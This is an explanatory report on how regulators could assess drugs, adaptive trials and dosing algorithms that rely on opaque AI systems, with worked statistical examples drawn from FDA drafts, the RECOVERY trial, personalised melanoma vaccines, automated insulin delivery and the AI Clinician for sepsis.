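FDA has gone furthest in accepting biological knowledge in place of large trials for treatments made for very few people. Its February 2026 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, covers individualised therapies for genetic conditions with a known cause, mainly genome editing, which changes a patient's DNA, and RNA-based therapies. Some of the mutations behind these conditions are too rare for a randomised trial to recruit enough patients.

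AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) explains that, under the framework, the sponsor must identify a specific abnormality clearly connected to the disease and develop a therapy that acts directly on it. The sponsor should also know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the therapy reached its target, and show that patients improved. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the first study in humans can then be the main evidence for approval. Investigators may be able to compare each patient's condition before and after treatment, without a separate control group.

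A 2025 case shows why evidence from a single patient can be convincing when doctors understand how a treatment should work. Doctors in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, who lacked a working enzyme for removing ammonia from the body. They made a gene editor to correct one of his mutations. After treatment, he could eat more protein while taking less of the medicine that controls ammonia. He could have improved for other reasons, and the doctors did not take a liver sample to confirm the edit. But the improvement was the expected result if the enzyme had started to work, and infants with this severe form of the disease do not usually recover on their own.

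In the earlier formula, a known cause raises the prior probability that the treatment works. Checking the target after treatment then tests for an intermediate effect that is unlikely to occur by chance. The FDA still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness and expects precise control of the product's sequence and structure.

A drug whose action nobody understands would not qualify for the framework even if scientists knew exactly what caused the disease, because its sponsor could not show that it acts on that cause or check that it had reached its target. An AI system's opaque reasoning would not be an obstacle in itself. If a model chose one gene editor out of 50 for reasons nobody could state, scientists could still read the editor's sequence and test in cells whether it corrects the mutation.

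An unexplained drug for a very rare disease is hard to get approved, because its sponsor can neither enrol a large trial nor use biology to make up for a small one. A dramatic effect might still be enough. If no more than 5% of untreated infants survive to age five, and eight of ten treated infants do, chance alone would produce a result that good in fewer than one in 500 million such trials. The main worry would be that the treated infants were healthier to begin with or had better care. FDA's June draft allows comparisons with patients outside the trial if the groups are very similar, the outcome is objective and the effect is too large for bias to explain fully.

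It is unclear how generously FDA will apply the framework. Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of its drug center, said it could cover even common diseases that met the criteria. Ropes & Gray questions which common diseases would qualify, and points to recent decisions in which FDA refused gene therapies and rare-disease treatments and asked for conventional randomised trials. In October, FDA proposed another approval framework, which Jensen (2026) describes in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies* as being for therapies that benefit different subsets of patients with the same disease. That framework would also do little for an unexplained drug if, like the February draft, it depends on knowing what each version of the treatment corrects.

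### Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval

The FDA says in its June draft that accelerated approval, which relies on a surrogate endpoint, still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness. It also asks sponsors who use a surrogate to provide scientific evidence of how the drug's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on patients' health.

The leukaemia drug imatinib shows how well approval based on an indirect measure can work. Prasad and Makary recall that FDA approved it in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. The disease depends on a single abnormal protein, which imatinib blocks, so there was good reason to think that better blood counts meant the drug was stopping the cancer. National statistics later showed a dramatic fall in deaths from the disease as doctors adopted the drug.

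A larger trial of the surrogate cannot supply this kind of reason for an unexplained drug. Suppose a trial makes it 97% certain that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, and there is a 60% chance that a drug that shrinks tumours also prolongs life. The chance that this drug prolongs life is then about 58%. Doubling the number of patients might raise the 97% to almost 100%, but it would not change the 60%. The drug might also shorten lives through some effect unrelated to the tumour. In CAST, the rhythm drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but shortened patients' lives in another way.

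Some surrogates are less of a problem. Trials of several classes of drug have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so an unexplained pill that lowered it would have a stronger case for approval than one that changed a little-studied protein in the blood, though its other effects could still cancel out the benefit. FDA prefers outcomes such as survival whenever they are feasible, and Arnold & Porter wonders whether this preference signals a wider change in how the agency views accelerated approval.

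### Whether an AI system's record could raise the prior

The prior in the formula can come from a track record instead of a mechanism. If half the drugs an AI system recommended turned out to work, its next recommendation would start with a prior of about 50%, even if nobody understood why. This is the best reply to the FDA's concern about poorly understood drugs. People already trust forecasters who are usually right but can't explain how they do it.

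The record of AI-derived drugs is too short to support this. The best-known analysis, which Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024, covered 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that, in that analysis, 21 of 24 compounds succeeded in phase 1 (about 87%) and four of ten succeeded in phase 2 (40%). With so few compounds, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 68% to 97% for phase 1 and from 12% to 74% for phase 2.

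Roland (2026) reports more recent figures in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. Among small drug companies over the latest three years, 75% of programmes that used AI succeeded in phase 1, substantially more than similar programmes without AI. Phase 2 success rates were about the same in both groups, and too few programmes had completed phase 3 to analyse. Roland says the cohort is relatively small because it includes only programmes whose use of AI the institute could verify.

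Success in phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that it mainly reflects the properties of the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI systems therefore seem to be good at designing molecules with suitable properties, but have not yet been shown to choose better ideas about disease. The prior that matters for approval is mainly how likely the idea about the disease is to be right.

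Even the phase 1 advantage may be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison, since 75% is only slightly above the 70% that FDA gives as typical for phase 1. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the data in the 2024 analysis came from the companies themselves, which did not use the label "AI-discovered" consistently. Companies may also be slower to announce failures than successes.

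A more basic difficulty is that the success rate of these drugs provides almost no evidence about molecules that no one can explain. Roland finds that the largest share of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that scientists already knew, so the rate reflects the quality of that human knowledge as well as the software. The rate also pools dozens of companies, so it provides little evidence about any one system.

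A persuasive record would come from one system, or from versions similar enough that results from one apply to the next. The developer would register each prediction before the trial and count every candidate, including those it dropped. The record would include drugs with unknown mechanisms, and the outcomes would come from phase 2 and phase 3 trials that measured benefit to patients. If 14 of 20 of these unexplained drugs passed phase 3, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from about 46% to 88%. Even the low end implies a prior of almost 50%, so a regulator could fairly treat the system's next candidate like an ordinary drug with a believable mechanism.

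Developers could gather some evidence sooner by having an AI system predict the results of other companies' trials before they report. If it made hundreds of these predictions, and about 80% of the drugs it rated 80% likely to succeed did succeed, that would show skill. But most of those drugs would have known targets. The system is also likely to be too optimistic about its own candidates, because it picks them for their high scores, and some scores are high by mistake.

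A sponsor could try to submit such a record as confirmatory evidence. FDA's June draft does not include AI predictions among its examples, but it allows for other sources. The sponsor would have to establish the model's credibility for that purpose and avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the system based its recommendation partly on the drug's phase 2 results, those results could not also serve as independent support for that recommendation.

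Until someone has built such a record, a larger trial is the more practical way to make up for a low prior. Based on Prasad and Makary's cost figures, 20 pivotal trials would cost between $600 million and $3 billion, although companies would run them anyway to test the drugs. Enlarging a single trial from 1,000 patients to 1,560 would add about $17 million to $84 million if costs rose in proportion to enrollment.

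## What adaptive trials can establish

When a sponsor needs more trial evidence to make up for being unable to explain how its drug works, an adaptive trial can help it learn more from each patient. In a conventional trial, investigators fix the number of patients, the doses and the odds of receiving each treatment before they start. In an adaptive trial, they analyse the results at planned points and may change some of these features under rules they wrote beforehand. The drug itself stays the same, unlike a treatment that software keeps adjusting.

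FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, but not unplanned changes to them, such as those a monitoring committee proposes after an unexpected result.

### What investigators can change

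The most familiar adaptation is stopping early, either because the drug is clearly working or because it has little chance of succeeding. Investigators can also start with several doses and drop those that perform worse. This is useful for an unexplained drug because pharmacologists have less basis for predicting the best dose. But E20 says an adaptive trial should not generally replace an earlier study of a wide range of doses. Without that earlier study, every dose in the main trial might be wrong.

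Investigators may also change the number of patients. They can do this safely if they look only at how much outcomes vary across the whole trial, without knowing who received the drug. If they look at the drug's apparent effect, the usual analysis can more than double the false-positive rate. Anyone who knows the rule for changing enrolment and the new target could also work out how well the drug is doing. *FDA's Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* suggests telling hospitals only that the trial has not reached its enrolment target.

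A trial can also enrol everyone at first and later admit only the kind of patient who seems to benefit. Under E20, the sponsor should have a reason, from earlier trials or from biology, to suspect in advance that these patients will do better. The sponsor of an unexplained drug would usually have to rely on earlier trials. An AI system might pick out likely responders for reasons nobody could state, but the sponsor could test its choice in a phase 2 trial and then use the same locked algorithm in phase 3.

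Finally, investigators can shift the odds so that more new patients receive whichever treatment is doing better. This appeals to patients, but it can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 40% of patients die in the first half of a trial and 20% in the second half, because hospital care has improved, and the drug makes no difference. In the first half, 100 patients receive the drug and 100 a placebo. The drug looks better early on by chance, so the algorithm gives it to 160 of the next 200 patients. At these death rates, 72 of 260 patients on the drug die (28%), compared with 48 of 140 on placebo (34%). The drug seems to save lives only because a larger share of the patients who took it enrolled in the second half, when care was better.

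Comparing patients within each half removes the illusion. E20 describes a version of this remedy in which investigators change the odds only once or a few times and combine the results from each period using weights they chose in advance.

### Why the rules come first

Each look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to succeed by luck. If investigators test once at the 5% level, a drug that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to help or harm. If they test at that level five times, after equal batches of patients, and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. The chance would be 23% across five separate trials, but it is lower here because each look includes the patients from earlier looks.

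To calculate this, statisticians express the difference between the groups as a z-score, the number of standard errors it lies from zero. If Z₁ to Z_k are the scores from k equal batches of patients, the score for everyone so far is

(Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k) ÷ √k

For a useless drug, each batch's score varies around zero in a known way, so statisticians can calculate how often the running score would cross any set of thresholds. A group-sequential design uses thresholds that keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%. Two well-known sets of thresholds divide that 5% differently across the trial's analyses.

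| Look | Chance of a false result so far, testing at 5% each time | p-value needed to stop (Pocock) | p-value needed to stop (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.016 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop a trial early, but a trial that runs to the end needs about 21% more patients than one with a single analysis to reach the same 90% power. The O'Brien–Fleming thresholds add only about 3%, because they require overwhelming evidence at first and almost the usual level at the end. They suit an unexplained drug better, since a trial that stops early only for an overwhelming result is more likely to run long enough to reveal harms.

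These calculations work only if investigators decide in advance on the thresholds and how they will schedule looks at the data. If they could look at any time and stop when they liked the result, nobody could tell how many chances the drug had been given. Even with proper thresholds, a trial that stops early tends to overestimate the benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is. E20 recommends using statistical methods to correct the estimate.

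### Current rules and drafts

FDA's guidance on adaptive designs dates from November 2019 and remains in effect. ICH members endorsed the E20 draft in June 2025, and FDA published it that September, marked as not for implementation. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies praised the draft overall but objected to having to put more effort into justifying adaptive designs than conventional ones. The extra effort seems reasonable for a trial with many adaptations, but less so for a trial with one planned early look at the data, which may add little uncertainty according to E20. E20 was apparently still a draft in late 2026, since FDA's list of the drug guidances it issued from mid-January to 20 October that year does not include a final version.

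The same list includes two related drafts. The January 2026 draft covers Bayesian statistics, which combine a trial's results with earlier information. The June draft covers master protocols, which let investigators study several treatments, diseases or patient groups within one trial. AABB's *FDA Releases Three Draft Guidances on Drug and Biologic Development* (2026) notes that the June draft adds advice on basket trials, which typically test one drug in several diseases. FDA released that draft alongside its revised draft on substantial evidence and a draft on using models of a drug's mechanism to choose the first dose for humans. The sponsor of an unexplained drug could benefit from a master protocol but could not build the kind of model the dosing draft describes.

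### The RECOVERY trial

The British RECOVERY trial shows how quickly a platform trial can sort useful treatments from useless ones. A platform trial compares several treatments with usual care and can add or drop treatments as it goes. RECOVERY began in March 2020, when doctors knew of no drug that prevented deaths from covid-19. A computer randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of the treatments. The main outcome was death within 28 days. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving what, but this matters less for deaths than for symptoms that patients report themselves.

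In June 2020, about three months after the first patient joined, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The table shows this result and six others.

| Treatment | Patients given it | Died within 28 days | Patients given usual care | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | 2,104 | 22.9% | 4,321 | 25.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1,561 | 27.0% | 3,155 | 25.0% |
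| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 1,616 | 23% | 3,424 | 22% |
| Azithromycin | 2,582 | 22% | 5,181 | 22% |
| Convalescent plasma | 5,795 | 24% | 5,763 | 24% |
| Tocilizumab | 2,022 | 31% | 2,094 | 35% |
| Baricitinib | 4,148 | 12% | 4,008 | 14% |

Dexamethasone, tocilizumab and baricitinib reduced deaths. The other four treatments had no detectable benefit, although researchers had biological reasons for trying them. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, had stopped the virus from multiplying in laboratory cells. In theory, steroids might calm the inflammation that was damaging patients' lungs or weaken the body's defences against the virus. In the trial, dexamethasone reduced deaths from 41.4% to 29.3% among patients on ventilators, but did not help those who needed no oxygen.

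In February 2020, scientists at the British company BenevolentAI and their colleagues reported that an AI-assisted search of medical knowledge had identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. They suggested that it might keep the virus out of cells as well as reduce inflammation. People could state and check this rationale, so baricitinib is not an example of a treatment with an opaque rationale.

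Ideas about mechanisms influenced which treatments entered the RECOVERY trial. There were far more possible drugs than it could test, even though an unusually large number of patients arrived with the same disease within a few months. Testing a long list of unexplained molecules would be much harder in a platform trial for a rare disease.

### An AI system that runs the adaptation

An AI system could read a trial's interim results and recommend dropping a dose or enrolling more patients. Even if nobody could explain these recommendations, the trial could still control its false-positive rate, for much the same reason that the validity of a randomised comparison does not depend on who proposed the drug.

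Investigators could divide the trial into two stages with different patients and let the AI system use the first-stage results to set the size of the second. They would then combine the z-scores from the two stages:

Z = √w₁ × Z₁ + √w₂ × Z₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

The investigators must choose the weights w₁ and w₂ before the trial. Z₂ comes from newly randomised patients, so if the drug does nothing, Z₂ varies around zero as usual, whatever the AI system saw in the first stage. A useless drug therefore still has a 2.5% chance of passing if the investigators set the threshold there. A bad recommendation could lead the trial to enrol patients needlessly or miss a drug that works, but it would not make a useless drug more likely to pass. If the system also chooses between doses or groups of patients, the analysis needs a further correction for the number of choices.

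This protection fails if information leaks between the stages. In a trial that counts deaths, for example, many first-stage patients may still be alive at the interim analysis. An AI system might use their blood tests to predict who will soon die, and change the trial accordingly. If those deaths then count towards the second stage, the second-stage results are no longer independent of the decision to change the trial. E20 warns about this problem in general, and an AI system that uses every available measurement seems especially likely to cause it. One solution is to count each patient's outcome in the stage they enrolled in, and to decide in advance how long to follow each group.

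For designs without such a guarantee, the sponsor can simulate the trial many times with a useless drug and count how often the drug passes. With 100,000 simulations, which E20 gives as a reasonable number, the estimated false-positive rate would usually be within about 0.1 percentage points of the true rate under the assumptions simulated. But no one can simulate every combination of dropout, enrolment and background illness. A neural network might behave sensibly in all the simulated cases and oddly in a real one, so the extra justification E20 calls for is particularly appropriate here.

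Under E20, an independent monitoring committee should also understand the adaptation rule and agree with it. Methods that let the committee depart from the rule are generally preferable, for instance if the more effective dose turns out to have an unexpected side effect. A committee cannot really agree with a rule that nobody can explain, so an opaque AI system would fit more easily if it only made recommendations that the committee could reject. The independent statisticians should run the system, because a sponsor that saw its inputs would learn the interim results.

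EMA's reflection paper adds rules for AI models that process or analyse data in pivotal trials. Developers must lock the models and the data preparation steps, and document both in the statistical analysis plan, before anyone opens the data that will test the drug. EMA does not accept models that keep learning during such a trial. If someone changes a model after unblinding in a way the plan did not specify, EMA treats the resulting analysis as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence. These rules do not exclude AI from adaptive trials, because a locked algorithm can still recommend changes to the trial.

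### An AI system that supplies the prior

In a Bayesian analysis, investigators start with a prior distribution, which states how likely they think each possible effect size is, and update it with the trial's results. The January 2026 draft covers using these methods for a trial's main conclusion. FDA says they may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, where there are fewer patients to enrol. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, calls the draft FDA's clearest endorsement yet of modern Bayesian methods for this purpose. It says the endorsement depends on sponsors justifying their use of earlier data and showing that it will not bias the results.

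An AI system's forecast could make a weak trial look convincing. Suppose the system predicts that a drug will improve a symptom score by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The trial then finds an improvement of 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Without the forecast, and treating all effect sizes as equally likely beforehand, the trial result gives about a 79% probability that the drug helps. Since the forecast and the trial are equally precise, the combined estimate is their average, 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.71. This raises the probability that the drug helps to almost 98%. If the FDA required a probability of at least 97.5%, the drug would pass, and so would about 22% of ineffective drugs with the same forecast.

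If the forecast is right, using it would reduce the number of patients and the time a trial needs. But the sponsor would need evidence that the forecast is reliable, such as a record of accurate predictions for similar drugs. Under E20, sponsors who borrow outside data should list all the potentially relevant sources and explain why they used some and rejected others. The data should generally be on individual patients and preferably come from randomised trials. A sponsor could not meet these requirements with an AI forecast if nobody knew what it was based on. ICH's members have not fully agreed on the section about Bayesian methods, so the final version may differ.

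### Predictions beside a control group or in place of one

An opaque model can make a randomised trial more precise without putting its conclusion at risk. Prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, is a method developed by the American company Unlearn. Its developers train a model on records of patients who did not receive the new drug. Before each participant starts treatment, the model predicts how that person would do on the control treatment. Statisticians then include the prediction in the analysis:

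outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome + unexplained variation

Treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for the control, so b is the drug's estimated effect. The analysis in effect subtracts the part of the difference between the groups that arose because one group happened to have a worse outlook. If ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes, the trial needs roughly 1 − ρ² times as many patients as it otherwise would. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 1,000 patients needs about 750.

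The model cannot create a false effect, apart from small errors that disappear in large trials, because the computer assigns treatment without using the model's predictions. Even if the predictions were random numbers, they would on average be equal in the two groups. A poor model therefore does not make a useless drug look good, though it does little or nothing to reduce the number of patients a trial needs. EMA qualified PROCOVA in 2022 for phase 2 and phase 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. For this use, a regulator has little need to know how the model makes its predictions, as long as the sponsor locked the model beforehand and gave it only information from before treatment.

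The safeguard disappears if the predictions replace the control group. Suppose patients with a progressive disease lose 8 points a year on a scale of daily functioning, and a drug has no effect on this decline. A model trained on older records predicts a loss of 10 points, because care used to be worse. In a randomised trial with PROCOVA, the prediction is 2 points too pessimistic for both groups, so the error cancels out. If the sponsor instead gives everyone the drug and compares them with the predictions, the drug appears to prevent a loss of 2 points. With 400 patients and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 0.5, so the false benefit is four standard errors from zero. Enrolling more patients would reduce the standard error without correcting the 2-point bias.

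RECOVERY's results show that such errors can be large. About 26% of usual-care patients died in the 2020 dexamethasone comparison, but only 14% died in the 2021 baricitinib comparison. By then most patients were receiving steroids, and many had been able to get a vaccine. A model trained on patients from the first months of the pandemic might have predicted a death rate near 26% for the later patients. Compared with that prediction, baricitinib would have appeared to prevent more than half of deaths, whereas the randomised comparison found a reduction of about 13%.

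Some sponsors might prefer a compromise that adds predicted patients to a small real control group. If 100 real control patients count equally with 100 predicted ones, the 2-point error in the earlier example shrinks to 1 point. The real patients' results could also reveal that the model is wrong, although a small group may not show this clearly. When randomisation is impossible, an AI-generated control group may still be better than an informal comparison with past patients, but the drug's effect would need to be much larger than the model's likely error.

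### AI in early trials

FDA has shown most interest in using AI to make decisions at an earlier stage. In April 2026, it asked for advice on a proposed pilot programme (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, 2026). The possible uses listed include adaptive designs, recruitment, safety monitoring, raising doses and deciding when to move from phase 1 to phase 2. ASHE's *FDA announces real-time clinical trials, request for information* reports that FDA announced the request along with a plan for sponsors to send it data during trials instead of at the end, and that FDA had already completed two trials to test the idea.

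Early trials are a sensible place to try opaque models, because later trials will check the conclusions. Under E20, an exploratory trial may have more adaptations, and general principles may be enough in place of an exact rule. But the risk to participants is immediate, since an algorithm that raises the dose too quickly could injure them.

FDA includes "explainable" among its principles for trustworthy AI and asks how to measure explainability, including for commercial systems whose makers keep the details secret. It also asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. Agreement would be reassuring, but it cannot show that the AI system makes better decisions. To judge that, FDA would need data on outcomes, such as how many patients suffered serious side effects and whether the chosen dose succeeded in later trials.

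Comments on the request closed on 29 June. The request imposes no new legal requirements, according to McGuireWoods' *Key FDA Updates*. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies and academics wanted clearer goals, specific measures of success and an oversight structure for the programme.

### What a faster trial leaves unknown

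An adaptive trial can find an effective dose sooner, but finishing sooner leaves less time for harms to appear. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. If 2,000 people take it in a trial, there is an 86% chance that at least one will be affected. If the trial stops after 1,000 people have taken it, the chance falls to 63%. Harms that take years to develop are likely to go unnoticed in either case.

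E20 says that investigators should not schedule the first interim analysis so early that they would know too little about safety. For long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening, ICH's standard is about 1,500 people treated in total, at least 100 of them for a year. Stopping early can also end the randomised comparison permanently, because doctors may then offer the drug to everyone in the control group. If some patients later develop heart disease, investigators will have no untreated group to compare them with.

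These gaps matter less for dexamethasone, whose side effects doctors already knew from decades of use, than for a new molecule with no known mechanism. The sponsor of such a molecule might therefore do better to use adaptation to choose a dose and drop failing treatments, and to keep the final comparison running after the benefit is clear, unless patients' lives depend on stopping.

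## Treatments an algorithm chooses or adjusts for each patient

Unlike the fixed drug in an adaptive trial, a treatment that software chooses or adjusts can differ between two patients in the same group, so the trial tests the treatment policy that assigns their doses or products. If X stands for what the software knows about a patient and π for the policy, then π(X) is the treatment that patient gets. A randomised trial estimates

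E[Y(π(X))] − E[Y(usual care)]

The average effect of the software's treatment policy is the average outcome if everyone followed the policy, minus the average outcome if everyone had usual care. The formula does not include the software's reasons, just as the formula for a pill's effect does not include how the pill works. But the average covers patients whom the software treated quite differently, and some of those treatments may have been bad.

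### How an average can hide harm

Suppose 800 patients join a trial of dosing software. Half follow the software's doses, half have usual care, and investigators score everyone's health on a 100-point scale. The software raises the score of 95% of patients by 10 points and lowers the score of the other 5% by 40 points. The average gain is

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 40) = 7.5 points

If scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the gain is about five standard errors from zero. The trial is a clear success, although the software badly harmed about 20 of the 400 people who followed it.

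Investigators cannot find those 20 people by looking for low scores. A patient with a low score may have been harmed or may just have been very ill, and nobody knows how that patient would have done under usual care. If all 20 had kidney disease, comparing the kidney patients in the two groups would reveal the harm, but someone has to think to make that comparison. Investigators usually name a few subgroups in advance, because testing 20 unrelated traits at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A doctor who could read the software's rule might notice that it ignored kidney function, but when the rule is opaque, investigators have less idea which subgroups to check.

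A fixed drug can hide harm in the same way, but investigators can check software further by running it on the control patients without acting on its output. If the software uses only data from before randomisation and recommends an unusually high dose for 30 people in each group, those 60 people form a small randomised trial of their own. Comparing their outcomes can show whether following the recommendation helped, even if nobody knows why the software made it. This works best for a single decision at the start of treatment. After several adjustments, a treated patient's data partly reflect the software's earlier doses, so the control patients are no longer comparable.

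The average gain also depends on who is treated. If vulnerable patients made up 20% of another hospital's patients instead of 5%, the average gain there would be (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 40), which is zero.

### Personalised cancer vaccines

Intismeran autogene is a vaccine that Moderna and Merck design separately for each patient. People with melanoma, a skin cancer, receive it after surgery together with pembrolizumab, a drug that helps immune cells attack tumours. A laboratory compares DNA from the tumour with DNA from healthy blood cells to find the cancer's mutations. Some mutations produce altered proteins, called neoantigens, that the immune system can learn to recognise. According to Moderna's *Exploring One Medicine for One Patient*, a proprietary algorithm then selects up to 34 mutations, and the company makes a strand of mRNA from which the patient's cells produce the matching protein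 fragments.

Programs for this task typically predict how strongly each fragment will bind to the patient's HLA molecules, which display fragments on the surface of cells to the immune system. A machine-learning model usually makes this prediction. The programs may also take into account how active the mutated gene is and how many of the tumour's cells carry the mutation. The product is only partly opaque, because people can state the general rationale and check that a chosen mutation is in the tumour and that the mRNA encodes it. However, they may not be able to say why one mutation ranked 34th and another 35th.

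The companies' phase 2b trial randomised 157 patients, of whom 107 received the vaccine with pembrolizumab and 50 received pembrolizumab alone. Everyone knew who was getting the vaccine. *Personalised neoantigen vaccines for precision oncology in Southeast Asia* reports that after 18 months, 79% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 62% of the others. The hazard ratio was 0.56, meaning the rate of recurrence or death was 44% lower in the vaccine group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.02, which just includes 1, the value for no effect. Moderna called the result statistically significant on a one-sided p-value of 0.0266, which would narrowly miss the 0.025 threshold that confirmatory trials commonly use. The advantage lasted, with Merck (2026) reporting a hazard ratio of 0.51 after a median of five years and a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.89.

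Making a different product for each patient proved feasible. *Artificial intelligence for translational personalized neoantigen cancer vaccine development* reports that 106 of the 107 vaccines passed their release tests, with a turnaround of about six to eight weeks. Most patients received the full 34 neoantigens, but some received as few as nine.

The phase 3 results, released in October 2026, are much stronger evidence. The trial randomised 1,137 patients, two-thirds to the vaccine and one-third to a placebo, and gave everyone pembrolizumab. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports a hazard ratio of 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.75. After two years, 82.2% of the vaccine group were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70.0% of the placebo group, a difference of about one patient in eight. Severe side effects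 were about equally common in both groups. It is too early to tell whether the vaccine prolongs life. Gardner (2026), in *Moderna, Merck shares fall on eagerly anticipated cancer vaccine results*, notes that the trial had met its main goal at an early planned analysis. The companies said in October that they were in contact with regulators.

For the first six months the two groups did equally well. After that, the hazard ratio was 0.42. One would expect this if the immune system needs time to respond to repeated doses. However, the later comparison leaves out patients whose cancer had already returned, so randomisation protects it less well against bias than it protects the main result.

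The trial compared the whole process, from sequencing to injection, with a placebo, so it did not test the algorithm's ranking of mutations. The results would have looked the same if 34 mutations picked at random from each tumour worked just as well. Testing the ranking would require a trial that randomised patients between the algorithm's choices and those of a simpler rule. A regulator does not need such a trial to approve the process, but without one nobody knows how much a worse ranking would matter.

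Some evidence suggests that the chosen neoantigens contribute to the benefit. Merck reports that, in a subset of patients, newly expanded families of T cells (a type of immune cell) were linked to the neoantigens in the vaccine. Vaccinated patients who stayed free of recurrence had a median of 42 such families, compared with 20 in those whose cancer returned. But people with stronger immune systems might both grow more of these cells and resist cancer better anyway. The melanoma trials also cannot show what the vaccine does without pembrolizumab. A new phase 3 trial in early lung cancer tests the vaccine alone as well as in combination.

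### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm sets how much insulin a pump delivers.

Brown and colleagues tested one such system, Control-IQ, in a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomised 168 people aged 14 or older, 112 to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without it. Over six months, the automated group's glucose was in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial. The control group stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about two and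 a half hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

Engineers wrote Control-IQ's rules and can explain them, but the same kind of trial would work for a system they could not explain. In 2024 Kovatchev and colleagues reported a trial of a neural network they had trained to imitate a conventional insulin algorithm. Fifteen adults used both for 20 hours each, in random order, and their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the conventional algorithm. The study was far too small to reveal rare failures, but it shows that investigators can directly compare an opaque controller with a transparent one.

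Outcome testing suits insulin because the results of a dose appear quickly and are easy to measure. A sensor that takes a reading every five minutes records about 50,000 readings per person in six months. If the software did badly for 5% of users, investigators could find many of them by comparing each person's readings with their earlier ones. This comparison is impossible when the outcome is a single death or recurrence. The user can also switch the automation off if an alarm sounds. Glucose is a good surrogate endpoint because long randomised trials have shown that better glucose control prevents damage to the eyes and kidneys.

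Even so, the trial covered only about 20,000 days of automated treatment. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 days would have had less than a one in five chance of appearing. Among 100,000 users, it would occur about once a day.

### The AI Clinician for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In a 2018 *Nature Medicine* paper, Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions.

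The developers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to reward. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The software worked in four-hour steps and received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died. It learned to recommend, on average, less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given.

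The developers then evaluated the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals. No patient in those records had received treatment from the AI Clinician, so they had to estimate what would have happened. The method gives more weight to records in which the doctors happened to act as the software would have. At each step, it divides the chance that the software would choose the recorded dose by the chance that doctors would choose it, and it multiplies these ratios over the whole stay:

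weight of a record = (software's chance ÷ doctors' chance) at step 1 × the same ratio at step 2 × …

By this estimate, the policy did better than the doctors. Deaths were also least common among patients whose actual doses came closest to the software's recommendations.

The weights cause a problem because few records closely match the policy from beginning to end. If doctors and software agreed 60% of the time at each step, they would agree throughout an 18-step stay in about one case in 10,000. The estimate could then depend heavily on a handful of patients in a database of tens of thousands. Gottesman and colleagues raised this problem in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare.

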